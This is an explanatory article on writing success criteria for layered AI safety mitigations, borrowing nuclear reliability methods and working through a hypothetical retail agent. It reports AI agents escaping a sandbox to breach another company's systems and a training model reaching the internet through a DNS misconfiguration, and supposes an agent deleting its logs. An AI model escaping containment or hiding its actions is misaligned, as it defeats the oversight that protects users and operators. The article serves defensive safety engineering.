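# Success criteria and independence requirements for layered safety mitigations in AI deployments

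## What is a safety case, and why does it rely on several mitigations?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, usually before a major decision such as starting up a plant or releasing a product. Reviewers then look for weak points, and a board or regulator decides whether the argument justifies going ahead. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, have started writing them too.

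A safety case for a dangerous system usually relies on several protective measures and assumes that if one fails, another will hold. To judge that assumption, we need to know how many of the measures have to work, how fast, and for how long, and whether there is reason to think they won't all fail together.

### Claim, argument, evidence and scope

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects a safety case to lead the reader from claims, through arguments, to evidence. *Safety cases*, the guide ONR inspectors have used since June 2026, defines a claim as an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence, for example that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of radioactive material. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to the evidence, which consists of facts such as test results, engineering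 calculations and operating records. A safety case also needs a scope, which sets out the site or activity it covers, the period it is valid for and the assumptions it makes.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives AI safety cases the same four parts, though it calls the top-level claims "objectives". In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope covers the model, who has access to it and what safeguards surround it. It also allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build software around it. Once improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

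In their account, a safety case differs from other safety paperwork in two ways. First, the system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Second, the argument has to be about outcomes, so a list of the good practices the developer followed is not enough. The developer must also explain why those practices reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

A hypothetical retailer wants to put an AI agent (a model that can act through software as well as write text) on its customer-service desk. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, issues refunds and queries the customer database. The hazard is that it sends customers' personal records to someone outside the company, either because a message tricked it or because it did a task in a way nobody authorised. The retailer's top claim might be that the chance of such a leak over six months is below some stated figure. Its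 argument would be that four protective measures guard against a leak, and its evidence would be tests of those measures. The scope would specify the version of the model, the tools the agent can use, the customers it serves and the six-month period.

### From Windscale to frontier AI

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Previously, a regulator wrote detailed rules and checked that operators complied. Under the new approach, the regulator set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to work out how to meet them and show that it had. Other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters of their own: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the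 Clapham derailment, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Nuclear site licences require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

A safety case can also exist on paper and have no effect. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 service personnel. The aircraft had a safety case, but, as ONR reminds its inspectors, operators at RAF Kinloss did not know it existed, and the full document was accessible from only one computer terminal.

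Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024. That March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described how a developer could argue that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold, such as 0.1%, over a fixed deployment window, the period the safety case covers. The same year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a programme of safety case "sketches", but warned that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. AISI's *Safety Cases* series, published between December 2024 and June 2025, includes a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

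Companies have since added safety cases to their procedures, with reservations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes. But in guidelines from September 2026, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Some safety engineers have deeper doubts. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for rethinking the foundations of frontier AI safety cases.

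### The mitigations around a deployed AI system

A mitigation is any measure that prevents or limits a harm. Some AI safety cases barely need one. The simplest kind of argument, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, is that the system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues makes this kind of argument. But an inability argument stops working once the system becomes capable enough to cause the catastrophe. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) that by August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. A developer in that position needs a different kind of argument.

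A safety case could argue that the model is able to do harm but reliably behaves well. Clymer and colleagues call this a trustworthiness argument, and it is difficult to rely on it alone. Engineers can check an aircraft control system against the specification they designed it to meet, but developers train an AI model on vast amounts of data and find out afterwards what it can do (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). Testing helps, but users may collectively put more effort into breaking the model than the testers did. Some inputs that cause terrible behaviour are also so rare that tests miss them, but they will eventually come up if the system has enough users.

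So developers put further measures around the model and argue that these would stop the harm even if the model misbehaved, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. In practice a deployed system has mitigations of both sorts, inside the model and outside it. The usual ones are these:

- Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to stay within the task it has been set.
- Classifiers, which are usually smaller models, read what goes into the main model and what comes out, and block or flag whatever looks harmful.
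- Fixed rules on tool calls are ordinary program code that checks each action the agent asks for, such as an email or a database query, and rejects any action that the rules do not allow.
- A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach.
- Monitoring with human response combines an automated watch on the agent's activity with people who receive the alerts and can stop the agent.

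These kinds of mitigation can overlap. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Likely violations of important security boundaries then go to staff. Help Net Security reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Such costs give developers a reason to ask how much each mitigation improves safety.

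The retailer's agent has four mitigations: its training, a classifier on inputs and outputs, a sandbox that enforces fixed rules on tool calls at its boundary, and monitoring with human response. A stack is all the mitigations between one hazard and the harm. A demand is one occasion when they need to act, such as when a message tries to trick the agent into sending out records. A mitigation holds on a demand if it does its specified job in the time allowed; otherwise it fails.

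### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. In a typical water-cooled nuclear reactor, ceramic fuel pellets trap most of the radioactive material, sealed metal tubes hold the pellets, a steel pressure circuit encloses the tubes, and a containment building encloses the circuit. The idea extends beyond physical barriers. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels of defence, which range from preventing faults, through detecting and controlling them, to emergency measures outside the plant after a release. Each level exists because the earlier ones might fail. ONR lists defence in depth among the sound safety principles that a robust safety case applies.

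AI developers have borrowed the term. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses it to mean stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy". In a later account, the company says it relies on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave, and relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system after release.

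Two incidents in 2026 show why the second layer is useful. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and then breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. In September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address book, and reached the live internet. This time the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the July incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert, which came during a live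 run, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew about the July incident.

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, stood one behind another. Every slice has holes, but a later slice will normally stop a hazard that passes through the first. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The holes also open, close and move. Some come from slips by the people on duty, and others from decisions that managers or designers made years before.

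The picture is popular because it doesn't require any slice to be free of holes. For the retailer, the hole in the agent's training might be a phrasing it never covered, and the hole in the sandbox might be a mistake in its network settings. The monitoring might have a hole at three in the morning, when nobody is reading the alerts. The hope is that if a demand gets through a hole in one slice, the next slice will stop it.

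### The multiplication argument

A little arithmetic turns that hope into a number. Suppose that the agent's training fails on one demand in ten, and that its classifier also fails on one demand in ten. Out of 1,000 messages that try to trick the agent into leaking records, 100 get past the training. The classifier then faces those 100 and misses one in ten of them, which leaves 10. Together the two mitigations fail on 10 demands in 1,000:

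1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100

If the sandbox and the monitoring each also fail on one demand in ten, the same calculation gives a failure rate of one demand in 10,000 for the whole stack.

A classifier that misses one attack in ten is not good enough to justify releasing the agent, and improving it a thousandfold may be impossible. Four mitigations that each miss about one attack in ten seem to achieve the same improvement together. They also seem easy to check, since a few hundred test messages are enough to measure a failure rate that high. The framework by Clymer and colleagues allows this kind of reasoning. A developer can attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into an estimate of the overall risk.

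The multiplication is correct if the failures are independent, and if one mitigation that holds is enough. The arithmetic establishes neither of those conditions.

Before anyone multiplies the mitigations' failure probabilities, the safety case has to say how many mitigations must hold, by when, and over what period. The calculation counts a demand as a success whenever at least one mitigation holds. But if the agent's training, classifier and sandbox all fail and the monitoring raises an alert, the outcome depends on how quickly the harm happens. If the agent was sending a single record, the record is gone before anyone reads the alert. If it was copying out the entire database over an hour, a person who steps in after fifteen minutes can save most of it. OpenAI's September incident is ambiguous in the same way, because the monitoring caught the model quickly, but the model had already reached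 the internet. Under the targets that Help Net Security reported in August, an alert should go out within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, and staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. A response within an hour can limit some harms but is too late for others.

The other gap is the assumption that the two mitigations are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails on the same demand. The calculation applied the classifier's ordinary failure rate to the 100 messages that had already got past the training, but those messages are not an ordinary sample. Many of them might be in a language that was rare in the training data of both the model and the classifier, which would make both more likely to fail on them. In the worst case, the classifier misses all 100, and the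 two mitigations together still fail on one demand in ten, no better than the training alone. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI mitigations fail together, but multiplying the failure rates is justified only if there is reason to believe that, in the particular stack under review, a message that gets past one mitigation is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

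## How is a success criterion for several mitigations written?

Nuclear engineers have long specified how many protective systems must work. They do this in probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how often a plant will have a serious accident. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and trace what follows if each protective system works or fails. Every path ends with the plant either safe or damaged. To sort the paths, analysts need a success criterion, which is the stated condition under which the stack of mitigations counts as having worked, including how many must hold and by when.

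### Success criteria for reactors

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024) sets out the method. "Level 1" is the part of the assessment that stops at damage to the reactor core. The analyst starts from a safety function, such as shutting the reactor down or removing heat from the core, then writes a success criterion for each system that contributes to it. The criterion states the minimum performance needed to carry out the function. Many systems consist of several trains, each a complete line of pumps, valves and pipes, and the criterion gives the number of trains that must work. It also gives a mission time, often 24 or 48 hours, for which they must keep working. If operators have to do something by hand, the criterion must account for the time they have.

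The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised some such criteria in 2011. *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* describes computer simulations of accidents at two nuclear plants, including the Surry Power Station. In one group, a large pipe breaks, cooling water pours out, and the plant has to replace it before the fuel overheats. Surry has three accumulators, which are tanks that discharge water when the pressure in the cooling circuit falls, and three high-pressure injection pumps. The NRC's risk model had counted the early stage of injection as a success only if two accumulators worked. The simulations supported a looser criterion of one accumulator or one high-pressure pump, and the NRC adopted it in its models of Surry and similar plants.

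The same simulations changed the criterion for an emergency procedure called feed and bleed. If a plant loses the feedwater that normally carries heat away, it can still cool the core by pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves. The NRC had required two relief valves to open, but one was enough in the simulations.

All of this requires a measurable definition of success. Engineers have no universal definition of core damage, so the NRC's analysts chose to treat the core as damaged once the metal cladding around the fuel passes 1,204 °C. That threshold is below the temperature of about 1,600 °C at which the cladding starts to react violently with steam. An AI developer similarly has to decide how many leaked records, or how many minutes of unauthorised access, count as the harm.

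The Surry revisions also show that k, the number of mitigations that must hold, has to be determined from how the plant behaves. Before 2011, plant owners set their criteria using different methods, some deliberately cautious, so plants that should have behaved alike ended up with different values. The IAEA prefers realistic criteria because overcautious ones can dominate the calculated risk and hide the weaknesses that matter. The NRC has since repeated the calculations for other plants, including the Duane Arnold Energy Center.

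Analysts also have to check whether the accident itself disables some of the mitigations. Suppose a pipe breaks in the part of the circuit where an emergency cooling train delivers its water. The train may run perfectly, but its water escapes through the break, so the IAEA guide does not let the analyst count that train. Analysts have to make similar exclusions in an AI safety case. If an agent that leaves its sandbox can also delete its activity logs, they cannot count the monitoring that reads those logs as a mitigation for a sandbox escape.

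### The single-failure criterion

A success criterion sets how many trains must work, and a separate rule sets how many to install. The traditional rule is the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still do its job if any one of its components fails. For example, the US Code of Federal Regulations requires a reactor's on-site electricity supply to perform its safety functions "assuming a single failure". If k trains are enough, the plant therefore needs at least k + 1, or k + 2 to keep this protection while one train is being repaired.

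In the rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, the definition counts several failures that follow from one occurrence as a single failure. If one flood can disable two pumps in the same basement, the design fails the test, and adding more pumps to that basement doesn't help. The AI equivalent of the flood would be one phrasing that gets past both the model's training and the classifier.

The single-failure criterion is easy to apply because it ignores probabilities, but this also means that two pumps that each fail half the time satisfy it as well as two excellent ones. The engineering institute IEEE (1995), in the corrected text of its standard for nuclear safety systems, therefore calls for a probabilistic assessment when a design meets the criterion but may still miss its reliability requirements. Similarly, a safety case for an AI system needs evidence of how often the backups work, in addition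 to showing that the design includes them.

### The parts of a complete criterion

"At least two of our four safeguards will work" sounds precise, but a reviewer could not test it. A complete criterion specifies eight things:

- The initiating event is what creates the demand. Analysts may group similar events to save work, but the IAEA guide then holds the whole group to the strictest criterion of any event in it.
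- The function is what the mitigations have to achieve, such as keeping the core cool or keeping records inside the company.
- The list of mitigations that count leaves out any that the initiating event would disable and any that cannot perform the function.
- The numbers k and n are the minimum number of mitigations that must hold and the total number on the list.
- The definition of "hold" gives the performance that each mitigation must reach, and how to treat one that does only part of its job.
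- The response time is the time after a demand begins within which a mitigation must act to prevent the harm.
- The deployment window is the period that the safety case covers, such as 90 days.
- The confidence is how sure the developer must be, on the evidence, that the stack meets the criterion often enough.

Of these, "hold" is the hardest to define. In a reactor, partial performance can be good enough, because water from one pump is as useful as water from another. Under the NRC's standard operating limits for Westinghouse reactors, a common American design, a plant should have two working emergency cooling trains. If both have faults, the plant is still above the bare minimum as long as together they can deliver the full flow of one healthy train.

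Partially effective AI mitigations rarely add up to a complete one. If a classifier and a set of rules each catch half of all attacks, they can't be counted as one complete mitigation, because both may catch the same half. Blocking three of five emails full of customer records on a single demand shouldn't count as 60% of a success either, because the other two still leak records. The safest convention is to count partial performance as failure unless the developer can show that it prevents the harm.

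A mitigation also depends on other equipment. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980) explained what "operable" covers, after the agency found that plant owners might be misunderstanding the word. A pump is operable only if it can do its specified job and the power, cooling water, controls and instruments it needs can do theirs. By that standard, AI monitoring is working only if the logs arrive, the alert reaches a screen that somebody is watching, and that person has a command that stops the agent.

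The definition of "hold" should also state how long a mitigation must keep working. A pump with a 24-hour mission time has not held if it starts on time but stops an hour later. Likewise, a shutdown has not held if an automatic process restarts the agent with the same task ten minutes later.

Confidence depends partly on the design's margin for error. In the NRC's simulations of breaks 15 cm wide or larger, cladding reached at most 812 °C in the cases the analysts counted as successful, almost 400 °C below the limit. They could accept considerable uncertainty in the model because a sizeable error would not have changed the verdict. A developer needs much better evidence for a mitigation that only just acts in time.

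### Response time, deployment window and restoration time

A safety case should state whether each duration it gives is a response time, a deployment window or a restoration time, because the same limit has very different implications for each. A response time of 24 hours would be far too slow against an agent that can copy a database in an hour. A deployment window of 24 hours would mean that the safety case expires after a day. A restoration time is the longest period for which operation may continue with a mitigation known to be out of action, and 24 hours might be quite strict for that.

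The speed of the harm determines how quickly a mitigation must respond. For actions by people, the IAEA guide measures the time available from when operators have enough information to act to when acting would no longer help. Operators must both diagnose the problem and act within that time. In the feed-and-bleed simulations, the tank that supplied the water lasted at least eight hours, and the core suffered damage about three and a half to four hours after the tank ran low. Even a fairly slow human response could therefore prevent the damage, if people could refill the tank or find another source of water.

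The deployment window measures how long the safety case can rely on its evidence. A longer window contains more demands and gives users, attackers and the developer more time to change the conditions under which the mitigations were tested.

Restoration time applies to a mitigation that staff know has failed. Reactor licences cover this case with limiting conditions for operation, which the US regulation *Technical specifications* (eCFR) defines as "the lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". When a reactor no longer meets one of these conditions, the operator must shut it down or take a remedial action that the licence's technical specifications allow.

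In the standard Westinghouse specifications, a reactor at power must have two working trains of emergency core cooling. If one breaks down, the operator normally has 72 hours to restore it. An operator that misses the deadline has six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby, where the nuclear chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot, and 12 hours to reach hot shutdown, a cooler state. If the plant can no longer deliver even one train's worth of water, the 72 hours do not apply, and the operator must immediately follow the general rule for shutting down.

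These numbers are consistent with the single-failure criterion. One train is enough to deal with a pipe break, and the second is there in case the first fails. With one train under repair, the plant can survive a pipe break but not a pipe break and another failure. In its 1980 letter, the NRC called the repair period a "temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion". Seventy-two hours is less than 1% of a year, so there is little chance that an accident happens in that period and the remaining train then fails. That chance grows with every further breakdown, so a safety case should also record how often mitigations are out of action.

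The time allowed to fix a fault depends on what protection remains. The standard specifications allow 24 hours for most faults in an accumulator, but only one hour when the containment building is not in working order. At a boiling-water reactor, an NRC specification allows seven days for a fault in one low-pressure cooling subsystem. Another plant's NRC specification allows 72 hours for a broken emergency diesel generator, or 14 days if the plant meets additional conditions.

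Sometimes the operator can reduce the danger instead of shutting down. Under the Westinghouse specifications, a reactor's maximum allowed power drops as the safety valves on its steam generators fail. With three working valves out of five, the limit is 46% of full power, and with two it is 28%. Similarly, an AI developer could let an agent look up orders but not send messages while its monitoring is down.

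Shutting down can also make things worse. If all three trains of auxiliary feedwater fail, the standard specifications suspend the rules that require a shutdown until one train is working again, because a reactor needs to get rid of heat while it shuts down and those trains do that job. Before an AI developer specifies "stop the agent" as a remedy, it should check what happens to the agent's unfinished work and who takes over.

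Another weakness of the restoration clock is that it starts only when somebody discovers the fault. Under the standard specifications, operators check the position of many emergency cooling valves every 31 days, but test whether the pumps start automatically only about every 18 months. A pump could therefore be broken for over a year before its 72 hours begin. A classifier can likewise stop working unnoticed after a software update, so a restoration time is of little use unless the developer also states how often it tests for such faults.

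### When does "at least k of n" make sense?

A k-of-n criterion treats the mitigations on its list as interchangeable, which is reasonable only if any k of them would be enough to prevent the harm. Suppose a developer lists two detectors, a sandbox and a set of fixed rules, and requires two of the four to hold. On some demand, both detectors raise the alarm, while the sandbox and the rules fail. Two of the four have done their specified jobs, so the criterion is met, but the agent keeps sending out records because no one has stopped it.

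A detector that cannot stop anything should therefore not count as a mitigation by itself. It can be part of one, together with the person who reads the alert and the command that shuts the agent down. These count as a single mitigation, which fails if any part fails. Where mitigations differ in what they can achieve, the developer should name the acceptable combinations. The revised Surry criterion, for example, accepts one accumulator or one high-pressure pump.

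Even when each mitigation can prevent the harm alone, requiring two to hold lets a developer find failures before they lead to harm. An attempt that only one mitigation stopped then counts as a breach, even though nobody was hurt, and the developer can investigate it and repair the mitigations that failed. If the criterion required only one, the developer would learn of a breach when the harm happened. Requiring two also guards against mistakes in judging whether a mitigation held, for example when a log records that the sandbox blocked a transfer but the data left by another route.

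A two-of-four criterion requires at least two mitigations to hold on every demand. This is stricter than the single-failure criterion, which requires a spare that can take over if something fails, because the spare must hold as well. A stack will therefore miss a two-of-four criterion more often than a criterion that requires only one mitigation to hold.

It also gives the developer a reason to make each mitigation more sensitive, which stops more legitimate work. If the retailer's agent makes 20,000 tool calls a day, nearly all legitimate, and the monitoring wrongly leads to a shutdown on one call in 1,000, there are 20 false shutdowns a day. If each closes the customer-service desk for 15 minutes, the desk loses five hours a day. Staff who see 20 false alarms a day may also start to dismiss alerts without reading them, and the monitoring then fails when an alert is real.

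One remedy is to act only when two detectors agree. If each is wrong on one call in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on one call in a million, and the false shutdowns fall to about one every 50 days. Surry uses this sort of voting to decide when its emergency pumps should switch from a storage tank to the water collected at the bottom of the containment building. Two of four sensors must signal that the tank is low, so a single faulty sensor can't trigger the switch, and the pumps can still switch if two sensors fail to signal.

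The drawback of voting is that an attack goes ahead if only one detector flags it. A voting system needs at least two signals before it takes any action, whereas under the two-of-four criterion for a stack, each mitigation can stop the harm alone and the second is a reserve. A safety case that uses both should distinguish between these requirements. If two detectors have to agree, it should count them as parts of one mitigation.

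### A criterion for the retailer's agent

The retailer from the earlier example can now write a criterion for its customer-service agent. It starts with the harm it fears most, a mass leak, which it defines as a single incident in which the records of more than 1,000 customers leave the company.

The initiating event is an attempted out-of-scope action, which here means any attempt, by an attacker or by the agent itself, to copy or send the records of customers the agent is not currently serving. The stack's function is to stop the action before it becomes a mass leak.

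The retailer then checks whether each of its mitigations could do that alone. Its classifier on inputs and outputs could not, because it classifies text and the leak happens through tool calls. The retailer replaces the classifier with an AI judge, a second model that reviews each action the agent proposes and can reject it. The other three mitigations stay on the list.

The monitoring is the slowest of the four, so it determines the response time. The retailer sets its database to release the records of no more than 30 customers a minute across all conversations. A leak can then reach at most 900 customers in 30 minutes, which is below the threshold of 1,000, so the retailer adopts 30 minutes as the limit on response time. If the alert appears after five minutes, staff have 25 minutes to read it, work out what is happening and shut the agent down. OpenAI's reported targets, which allow up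 to an hour for alert and review, would be too slow here.

The database limit doesn't count as a fifth mitigation because it slows a leak without stopping it. But the monitoring depends on the limit, so if the limit is off, the retailer has to treat the monitoring as disabled. This dependence is also why the retailer puts the limit in the database and not in the sandbox, where one fault could disable two of the four mitigations.

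A leak of a single record needs a separate criterion. It is over too quickly for monitoring to help, so the retailer would have three mitigations to rely on.

For the mass leak, the retailer defines what it means for each of the four to hold:

| Mitigation | It holds if | It fails even if |
|---|---|---|
| Trained scope-keeping | the agent makes no out-of-scope tool call | the agent warns about the action before taking it |
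| AI judge of actions | the judge rejects every out-of-scope call before it runs | the judge flags a call but lets it run |
| Fixed rules with a sandbox | the rules or the sandbox block every out-of-scope call | they block most of the calls in the attempt |
| Monitoring with human shutdown | a person shuts the agent down within 30 minutes of the first out-of-scope call, and it stays down until staff have reviewed the incident | an alert goes out within 30 minutes but nobody acts on it |

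Reactor engineers can usually count how many emergency cooling trains worked, because the trains can all run at once. The agent's mitigations act one after another. If training keeps the agent from making the call, the AI judge has nothing to reject. "Two of four hold" must therefore mean that two mitigations either stopped the action or would have stopped it had it reached them. The retailer can check this by replaying an attempt in a test copy of the system with the earlier mitigations switched off.

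Replay works less well for actions that originate with the agent. If training prevents such an action, there may be no record of the demand. The first visible sign is usually an out-of-scope tool call, which occurs only after the training has failed. For these attempts, the criterion therefore requires two of the remaining three mitigations to work.

The retailer sets k at two for the reasons above. If it chose one, it could not distinguish a stack with several working mitigations from a stack with only one left. If it chose four, any single failure would breach the criterion, and staff would spend their time investigating attempts that the other three mitigations had stopped.

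The retailer first planned a six-month deployment window but shortened it to 90 days because it expects the model's supplier to release updates and attackers to find new methods. A new model version, a new tool or a change to any of the four mitigations ends the window early.

"Every attempted action" is the right standard to aim at, but testing cannot prove that it is met. The retailer therefore also sets a limit of one breach in 1,000 attempts and requires 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. It sets a restoration time of 24 hours, during which the agent may run with one mitigation out of action, since three are left and one of those can still fail. With two out of action, both of the others would have to hold every time, so the retailer suspends the agent and its staff take over the conversations. Under this rule, if no one reads alerts between midnight and six, the monitoring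 is out of action for six hours every night, and a fault in the AI judge during those hours would be enough to suspend the agent.

In the safety case, the claim reads:

> The agent has four mitigations: trained scope-keeping, the AI judge, the fixed rules with the sandbox, and monitoring with human shutdown. For 90 days from release, at least two of them hold on every attempted out-of-scope action, and the action stops within 30 minutes of the first out-of-scope tool call. Tests give 95% confidence that the stack breaches this condition on no more than one attempt in 1,000. The retailer suspends the agent if one mitigation is out of service for more than 24 hours, or as soon as two are out of service at once.

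To calculate the chance of a breach, an analyst needs a failure criterion, which the IAEA guide defines as the logical inverse of the success criterion. If success means that at least two of four mitigations hold, failure means that at least three fail. That can happen in five ways: all four fail, or any one of the four holds alone. In the four cases where one mitigation holds, it still prevents the mass leak.

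## How is the chance of meeting the criterion calculated?

The retailer can calculate its chance of breaching the criterion by adding the probabilities of the five ways to breach it. For that it needs each mitigation's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the mitigation fails when an attempt occurs. The basic calculation assumes a value of 0.1 for each of the four mitigations. Whether tests could support that value is a separate question. All the arithmetic that follows also assumes that the mitigations fail independently.

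### The k-of-n formula

One of the five ways is that only the fixed rules hold. The agent's training, the AI judge and the monitoring each have a 0.1 chance of failing, and the rules have a 0.9 chance of holding, so the chance of this case is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009. There are four such cases, one for each mitigation that could be the only one to hold, and together they have a chance of 4 × 0.0009 = 0.0036. The case where all four fail adds 0.0001, which brings the total to 0.0037.

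The general version is the binomial formula. If each of n mitigations fails with probability q, the chance that exactly i of them hold is

C(n, i) × (1 − q)ⁱ × qⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. The stack breaches a k-of-n criterion when fewer than k mitigations hold, so the chance of a breach is the sum of this expression for every i from 0 to k − 1. With four mitigations and q = 0.1, the results are:

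| Mitigations that must hold | Chance of a breach per attempt | Roughly one attempt in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0037 | 270 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.0523 | 19 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.3439 | 3 |

The retailer's limit is one breach in 1,000 attempts. With these failure rates, the chance of a breach under the two-of-four criterion is almost four times that limit, even if the mitigations fail independently. To meet the limit, each mitigation would have to fail on no more than about 6.4% of attempts. For actions that originate with the agent, two of the remaining three mitigations must hold, and the chance of a breach is 0.028.

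The formula can also make a system of unreliable components look reliable. In *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a NASA reference sheet, Adams gives the example of a spacecraft with four gyros, of which at least two must work. Each gyro needs at least one of its two sensors, and each sensor has only a 53% chance of surviving. Each gyro then works with probability 0.77, and at least two of the four work with probability 0.96. Adams lists independence and an equal chance of success for every component among the conditions for using the formula, and warns that it does not address failures with a common cause.

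### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts usually draw the possible outcomes before they calculate anything. An event tree starts from the initiating event and works forward. At each mitigation the path splits in two, one branch for "holds" and one for "fails", so four mitigations give 16 paths. Out of 10,000 attempted out-of-scope actions, the tree for the retailer's agent predicts that:

- all four mitigations hold on 6,561;
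- three hold on 2,916;
- two hold on 486;
- one holds on 36;
- none holds on 1.

The last two groups are the 37 breaches. Only one of the 37, the attempt on which none holds, is a mass leak.

The retailer would not see all 16 paths in normal operation. The agent's training stops 9,000 of the attempts, so only 1,000 reach the judge. Of these, 100 reach the rules and sandbox, and 10 reach the monitoring. The retailer can count leaks from normal operation, but it needs the replays in its test copy to count breaches.

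A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from the failure, here "fewer than two mitigations hold", and asks what could have caused it, then what could have caused each cause. Causes are joined by gates. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of the events below it happens, and an AND gate does so only if all of them happen. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the NRC. NASA was slower to adopt it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

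The tree yields a list of minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. *STK3405*, a set of university lecture slides by Huseby and Dahl, shows that a two-of-four system has four minimal cut sets, one for each choice of three components. Each has a probability of 0.001, so they add up to 0.004. This is slightly too high because the case where all four components fail is counted four times, once in each cut set. Subtracting the probability of that case, 0.0001, three times gives 0.0037 again.

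Fault trees are most useful when a mitigation has several parts. In the retailer's tree, an OR gate joins the three parts of the monitoring, which are the alert, the human response and the shutdown command. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates chemical plants, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in 100 may be achievable. If the operator and the alert each fail one time in ten, and the command one time in 100, the monitoring's probability of failure on demand is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.2, compared with the original 0.1, which allowed only for the operator.

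### Mitigations with different failure rates

If only one mitigation has to hold, the analyst multiplies the failure probabilities, whether or not they are equal. For a two-of-four criterion, the binomial formula doesn't apply when the rates are unequal, so the analyst calculates each of the five cases separately. Suppose that the training fails on 0.1 of attempts, the judge on 0.08, the rules and sandbox on 0.02 and the monitoring on 0.2. The average is still 0.1.

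| What happens | All fail at 0.1 | Unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| None holds | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Only the training holds | 0.0009 | 0.00029 |
| Only the judge holds | 0.0009 | 0.00037 |
| Only the rules and sandbox hold | 0.0009 | 0.00157 |
| Only the monitoring holds | 0.0009 | 0.00013 |
| Total chance of a breach | 0.0037 | 0.0024 |

The unequal stack does better. *The Reliability of K Out of N Systems*, an article in *The Annals of Probability*, proves that replacing unequal reliabilities with their average can only lower the calculated reliability, as long as every component is reliable enough. For a two-of-four criterion, each mitigation must work on at least a third of demands. If they all do, an analyst who knows only the average failure rate can use it for all four without understating the risk.

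The separate cases also show where improvement would help. Two-thirds of the breaches in the unequal stack come from attempts on which only the rules and sandbox hold. Making the rules perfect would hardly reduce these breaches, since the rules already hold on those attempts, but halving the monitoring's failure rate would halve them.

### The floor set by a shared component

Suppose the retailer builds a small program, a controller, that carries out every block and shutdown. The judge, the rules and the monitoring staff all send it their decisions. If the controller fails, none of the three can stop anything, and the stack breaches its criterion however well the training works. In the fault tree, the controller is a minimal cut set with a single member.

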